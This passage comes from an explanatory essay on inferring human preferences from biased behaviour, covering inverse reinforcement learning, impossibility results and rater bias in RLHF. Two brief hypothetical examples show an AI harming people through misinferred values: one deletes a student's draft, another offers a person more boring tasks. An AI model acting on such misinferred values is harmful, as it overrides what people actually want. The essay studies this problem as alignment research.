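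An observer who does not allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the second episode as noise. Inferring that much noise leaves the observer able to predict little about the agent's later choices. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe, and 54 per cent of the subjects agreed that it does.

Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority for the cafe, but the evidence for one is weak. They give a 95 per cent interval of ±7 points, which runs from 47 to 61 per cent and so includes an even split. Even that interval seems narrow. For 50 independent yes-or-no answers, the usual formula gives

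1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or ±14 points, and it would take about 195 such answers to reach ±7. Graded answers could vary less and give a narrower interval. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, 54 per cent is 27 people out of 50, and coin tosses would produce at least that many about a third of the time.

The result does count against a simpler theory, that people assume whatever someone chooses most often is what they value most. If all the subjects had reasoned this way, almost none would have picked the cafe, but even the wider interval puts the share who did at 40 per cent or more. However, subjects who were confused and guessed would also have split about evenly. A better test would ask each subject for both an explanation and a preference, and check whether those who mention temptation are the ones who pick the cafe.

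The similarity between 54 per cent and 0.59 is also hard to interpret, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. If every subject were 59 per cent sure of the cafe and chose the more likely answer, all 50 would choose the cafe. The two figures should match only if the subjects' answers split in proportion to the model's probabilities, either because their judgements differ or because each subject picks at random with those probabilities.

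The model's figure of 0.59 also depends on its prior for noise, because three episodes are too few to outweigh that prior. The authors report that the figure rises as they make high noise less likely in advance. As a simplified example, suppose that the whole case for donuts rests on the agent being very noisy. The odds in favour of the cafe are 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44 to 1. Halving the prior odds of high noise doubles this to 2.88, a probability of 0.74. Doubling them reduces it to 0.72, a probability of 0.42, which makes donuts the more likely preference.

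### People as the standard

These experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's. They can't test whether those inferences are correct, because the agent is only a path on a map and nobody can ask what it wanted. The subjects judged someone else's preferences, although the original grant proposal had included a comparison with people's judgements about their own.

Evans and colleagues chose this standard because they assume people are skilled at reading others' preferences in simple, familiar situations. Kumar adds that existing algorithms for learning preferences were still primitive, so the authors treated human judgement as a "gold standard", at least for everyday cases. This is reasonable for a first check, because a program that could not infer why someone might take a detour to avoid a donut shop would be missing something most people understand.

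However, people may be poor judges of temptation in others. *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* notes several studies in which people chose more impulsively for themselves than they predicted others would. In one, by Ziegler and Tunney, participants chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of money for themselves or for other people. They chose least impulsively for complete strangers. *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?* attributes this to an "empathy gap", in which an observer underestimates how strongly the other person feels.

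Most of this research is about predicting or making choices, whereas the AAAI subjects explained choices that an agent had already made. But if the same gap affects explanations, human judges will underestimate how often a stranger gives in to temptation and be too quick to conclude that he simply likes donuts. A model that agreed with them would share the error. Judges would be even less reliable on the harder problems that the authors hope such systems will eventually help with, such as plans too long or complicated for a person to follow. Evans and colleagues conclude with two priorities for further work: more realistic applications, and alternatives to human inferences as the standard for evaluating algorithms.

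## Later work: separating biases from preferences, and asking people directly

The workshop paper and the AAAI paper were short and left little room to explain the method. In spring 2016 Evans began writing agentmodels.org, the online textbook that is the source of Fred, Tom and other examples above. According to Kumar, the authors wanted to explain their approach in detail to specialists and to reach people who knew mathematics and programming but not machine learning. The textbook comes with an open-source library, so readers can run the agents and change their biases.

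### Accurate predictions, wrong values

Inverting a model of a biased agent recovers the agent's preferences only if the model is right. In a 2017 post, Evans and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt point out that the model can be misspecified even without an unusual bias, because an observer may misjudge which actions a person could take, what she knew, or which long-term plan she was following. If she walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she wanted a walk.

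Their example of a long-term plan is someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program built on the assumption that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A program that takes the goal into account could be right every day, but if its model of how the work leads to the goal is slightly wrong and it mispredicts two days, it scores 98 per cent. Anyone who picks the more accurate program will then have the one that is wrong about what she wants, and it will offer her more boring tasks.

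The available data can make this worse. Online services hold short records of many people, or long records that cover only what someone does online. Such records would probably include the course notes a student read but not the exam, and without the exam there is little evidence that the reading had a purpose.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this. Someone working towards a goal does the task in a particular way, so a program that models the goal correctly should predict the details better. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence, even though linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure. As one remedy, they suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to what the person values, such as what she does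 on day 100.

### Behaviour fixes only a combination

Longer and better records would solve some of these problems. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Evans also worked, ask what an observer could infer from a complete record. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person any longer would add nothing.

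They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of the biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose, for simplicity, that Fred smokes every day. At least three very different pairs fit:

| Fred's planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What Fred does |
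|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Smokes |

The same construction applies to everything a person does over a lifetime. The first reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The second is the negative of the first, and a perfect minimiser of it would behave the same way. The third planner would produce this behaviour from any reward function, so we cannot rule out any reward function from the behaviour alone.

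To infer from Fred's nicotine patches that he wants to quit, we therefore have to assume that he doesn't buy them for their own sake. The first reward function gives him a point for buying the patch and another for smoking anyway.

Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can narrow its reward function down to versions that differ only in scale, and that difference is harmless. This no longer works when the planner is also unknown, and the resulting mistakes can be serious. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, g, between the best and worst possible policies. Fred's behaviour cannot rule out either R or −R. For any policy a program follows on Fred's behalf, the losses under R and −R add up to g, because any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. One of those losses must therefore be at least g/2.

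### Why simplicity does not help

One could reply that the second and third explanations are perverse, and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong test this reply in the NeurIPS 2018 version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

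In any pair that fits Fred, applying the planner to the reward function produces his policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table come close to this minimum because each needs only the policy and a few more lines of code, such as a loop that finds the highest reward.

A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if an observer found the realistic planner and reward function, negating both would give an opposite explanation of nearly the same length.

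Mindermann and Armstrong prove the claims about the three pairs and the minus signs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer. They support the conjecture by noting, for example, that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

### Where the assumptions come from

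Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result to the AAAI paper. They count six planners in it: softmax-rational, Naive and Sophisticated, each either fully informed or uncertain about which restaurants are open. They find it unsurprising that the inference works, because there are so few candidates and none is an agent that tries to do badly. They add that this is "no criticism of that paper", since nobody can infer anything without some assumptions.

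They also argue that the paper's conclusions, such as its finding that Alice is either very noisy in her choices or Naive, constrain the planner and reward only in combination. Softmax choice probabilities depend on α times the difference in utility, so halving every difference has the same effect as halving α, and an agent that seems very noisy may instead care little which restaurant it reaches.

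The disagreement is therefore about where the assumptions come from. Evans and his co-authors took theirs from psychology and economics, and checked the results against human judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because observing more behaviour cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour. They describe someone at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears and looks at the floor. To infer that he wanted to spell the word correctly, an observer must already assume that embarrassment is a sign of failure. People often agree about such cases, so they presumably share these assumptions, and the AAAI experiments can be read as using them.

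### Learning the biases from data

The observer could also try to learn how people plan instead of choosing from a list of biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate why this is appealing with a student who starts a paper a month before it is due but misses the deadline because they expected the work to take only two weeks. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a program acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

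Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The demonstrators were an optimal agent, a Naive and a Sophisticated discounter, a Myopic agent, and two agents that misjudge probabilities in opposite directions, each simulated with and without softmax noise. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to imitate their planning, then adjusted the rewards until the network's plans matched what the demonstrator did.

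To avoid the impossibility result, they needed extra assumptions. All versions assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. One version also knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. Another knew none of them but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are close to optimal. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

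| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 |
| Network assumes softmax choice | 79.7 |
| Network learns the planning, some rewards known | 89.5 |
| Network learns the planning, starting from optimal | 86.4 |
| The same without the optimal start | 2.6 |
| Exact planning formula, no learning | 71.9 |

The score of 2.6 illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point. The same network and data produced almost nothing useful without the assumption that the demonstrator is roughly competent.

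Shah and colleagues conclude that the network loses more from imprecise planning than it gains from learning the biases. For a noiseless optimal demonstrator, the exact formula scored 98.1, against 86.9 for the network that knew some rewards. The formula also scored 96.1 for the noiseless Naive agent. But averaged over all twelve demonstrators, it did worse than both successful learning methods, so the results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may plan differently from one task to the next.

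### Inferring how far someone plans

A compromise is to assume a planning method and infer only how much of it a person carries out. The workshop paper did this for its Myopic and Monte Carlo planners. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) generalized the idea in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Their agent can stop its search at any point, and the observer infers the stopping point, or budget, together with the agent's goals.

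This requires much less computation. An observer who considers six planning bounds would normally have to compute six plans. A search that runs to the largest bound passes through the smaller ones on the way, so one run produces all six.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents with budgets from 1 to 20 steps looked for exits from a maze. The method predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. As in the workshop paper's simulations, the method had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of planner that had produced the data.

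The other two tasks used human data. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the researchers inferred how many rounds of reasoning about the listener went into each description. When they grouped players by skill, their method identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for softmax. When they grouped games by difficulty, the figures were 82.7 per cent for their method and 83.5 per cent for softmax. In chess, with players grouped by rating, their method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves. The best existing method, which adjusts a different part of the search, predicted 43.77 per cent.

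The inferred budgets are more persuasive than these small differences. They were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as expected if they measure how much people think. But a chess player's goal is known in advance. The colour game was the only human task in which the observer had to infer what someone intended, and the method made almost no difference there.

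### When the observer knows the bias exactly

Suppose an observer knows that Fred discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, whether he is Naive, and how noisy his choices are. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this is still not enough to identify his preferences.

Fred's earlier figures, in the first row below, show why. The reward function in the second row makes him equally likely to smoke:

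| Pleasure now | Harm tomorrow | Value when deciding (k = 1) | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 | 10 − 7.8 = 2.2 | −5.6 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The observer's model of his bias is correct, and his daily choices still do not show whether he would be better off without cigarettes.

The general result concerns softmax versions of the Naive and Sophisticated agents. In softmax, only the differences between the actions available in a state affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

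Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the value the agent gives to action a in state s, including its discounted future, and Φ is any function of the state alone. They also prove that for every reward function and every choice of Φ there is a second reward function that satisfies this equation.

This ambiguity matters when a program is meant to plan for Fred without his bias, but not when an observer only wants to predict what he will do in the same environment. Fred gives a reward one step away a relative weight of 1/2, while a planner that doesn't discount gives it a weight of 1. Whenever these two weights differ, in almost every environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes next, every reward function has an alternative that explains the behaviour equally well but leads to a different plan. A related theorem covers agents that plan up to a fixed horizon, as the Myopic agent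 does, but it shows only that the problem arises in some environments.

The proof assumes that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, which is true of the walks and deadlines in the 2015 papers. It also assumes that the reward function can give any value to any step. The AAAI paper allows only a few unknown utilities, which excludes many of the rivals, but both rows of the table would remain. An observer could distinguish these two by offering the cigarette a day ahead, when only the Fred in the second row would accept it. But the theorem also applies to the larger problem that includes this offer, so there are new rivals, such as a Fred who enjoys declining things. The observer needs a prior that makes such people unlikely, and cannot get that prior from more data.

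### Systematic error in training language models

Learning from human choices is now a standard part of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is softmax choice with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

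Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and β has the same role as α. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe this formula as the standard model in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, usually with one fixed β for all raters and questions. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that many of the newer methods that train directly on preference pairs also use it. The formula is also standard in economics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

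Fred's problem therefore recurs with raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of tired or careless raters who assume that longer answers are better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that raises how often raters prefer one answer to another from 50 to 53 per cent. A reward model that fits this exactly, with β = 1, learns a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, between two equally good answers. As with Fred, more data from the same raters would not correct this.

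Horter and colleagues keep the softmax formula but change β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and they set

β = logistic(c · (θ − D))

where the logistic function gives a number between 0 and 1, and c and θ control how sharply β falls as D rises. Suppose that three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With equal values of β, the reward model favours the biased answer. If the biased choices get β = 0.1 and the other gets 0.9, their combined weight is 0.3 against 0.9, and it favours the correct one. Horter and colleagues report that language models trained in this way choose biased answers less often. They simulated the raters, however, typically by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

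This method discards evidence that the 2015 approach would try to interpret. If every choice a person makes on some question is biased, as with Fred's daily smoking, reducing the weight of those choices leaves nothing to learn from. The method also needs a language-model judge that can already recognise bias, so the normative assumptions now come from that model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still lists the older alternative of correcting biases by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, and cites the AAAI paper for it.

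Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, suggest testing the person instead. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes. The option then seems to the user to succeed 70 per cent of the time, so the user acts exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does succeed that often, and the observer cannot tell the two apart however long they watch.

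An observer who can make the option fail on purpose may do better. After a series of failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough series lets the observer tell the two apart with arbitrarily little error, if the user was confident enough in the option beforehand. The proof covers biases that grow with the user's confidence, but not fixed misperceptions like the one in the example.

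### From hidden utilities to considered judgements

Meanwhile, Evans and Stuhlmüller had begun to work on asking people directly, and by September 2016 they had a project with David Krueger called "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". As Kumar describes it, they wanted to use machine learning to reproduce the judgement a person would reach after long deliberation. Such judgements are hard to obtain, so the system would learn mainly from more easily obtained substitutes and choose which deliberated judgements to request. In his 2017 slides, Evans describes a similar trade-off for a reinforcement learner that can ask a human to score its actions. The learner tries to maximise its total reward minus c for each question it asks.

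The 2018 report *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* had the same aim. Stuhlmüller's organisation, Ought, worked on breaking deliberation into small steps. Kumar lists the judgement project after the two 2015 papers but does not say they led to it.

An observer that predicts a person's considered judgement no longer has to divide behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Suppose a program has to decide whether to order cigarettes for Fred. The 2015 approach infers a utility function from his smoking, but researchers can't observe his actual utility function to check the result. The newer approach predicts what he would say after an hour's thought, so researchers can give him the hour, ask him, and measure the error. His quick answers and past purchases are still useful, but only as evidence of his later answer, and the program can learn from examples how much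 weight to give them.

Some normative assumptions remain, because someone has to decide that Fred's considered answer should count for more than his behaviour, how long he should think, and what information he should have. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so an hour's thought may not lead to a single answer. Fred can judge a plan about cigarettes in an hour, but some plans are too long or technical for anyone to judge in the time available. Breaking deliberation into smaller questions is meant for such cases, but it works only if the answers combine into a sound answer to the original question.
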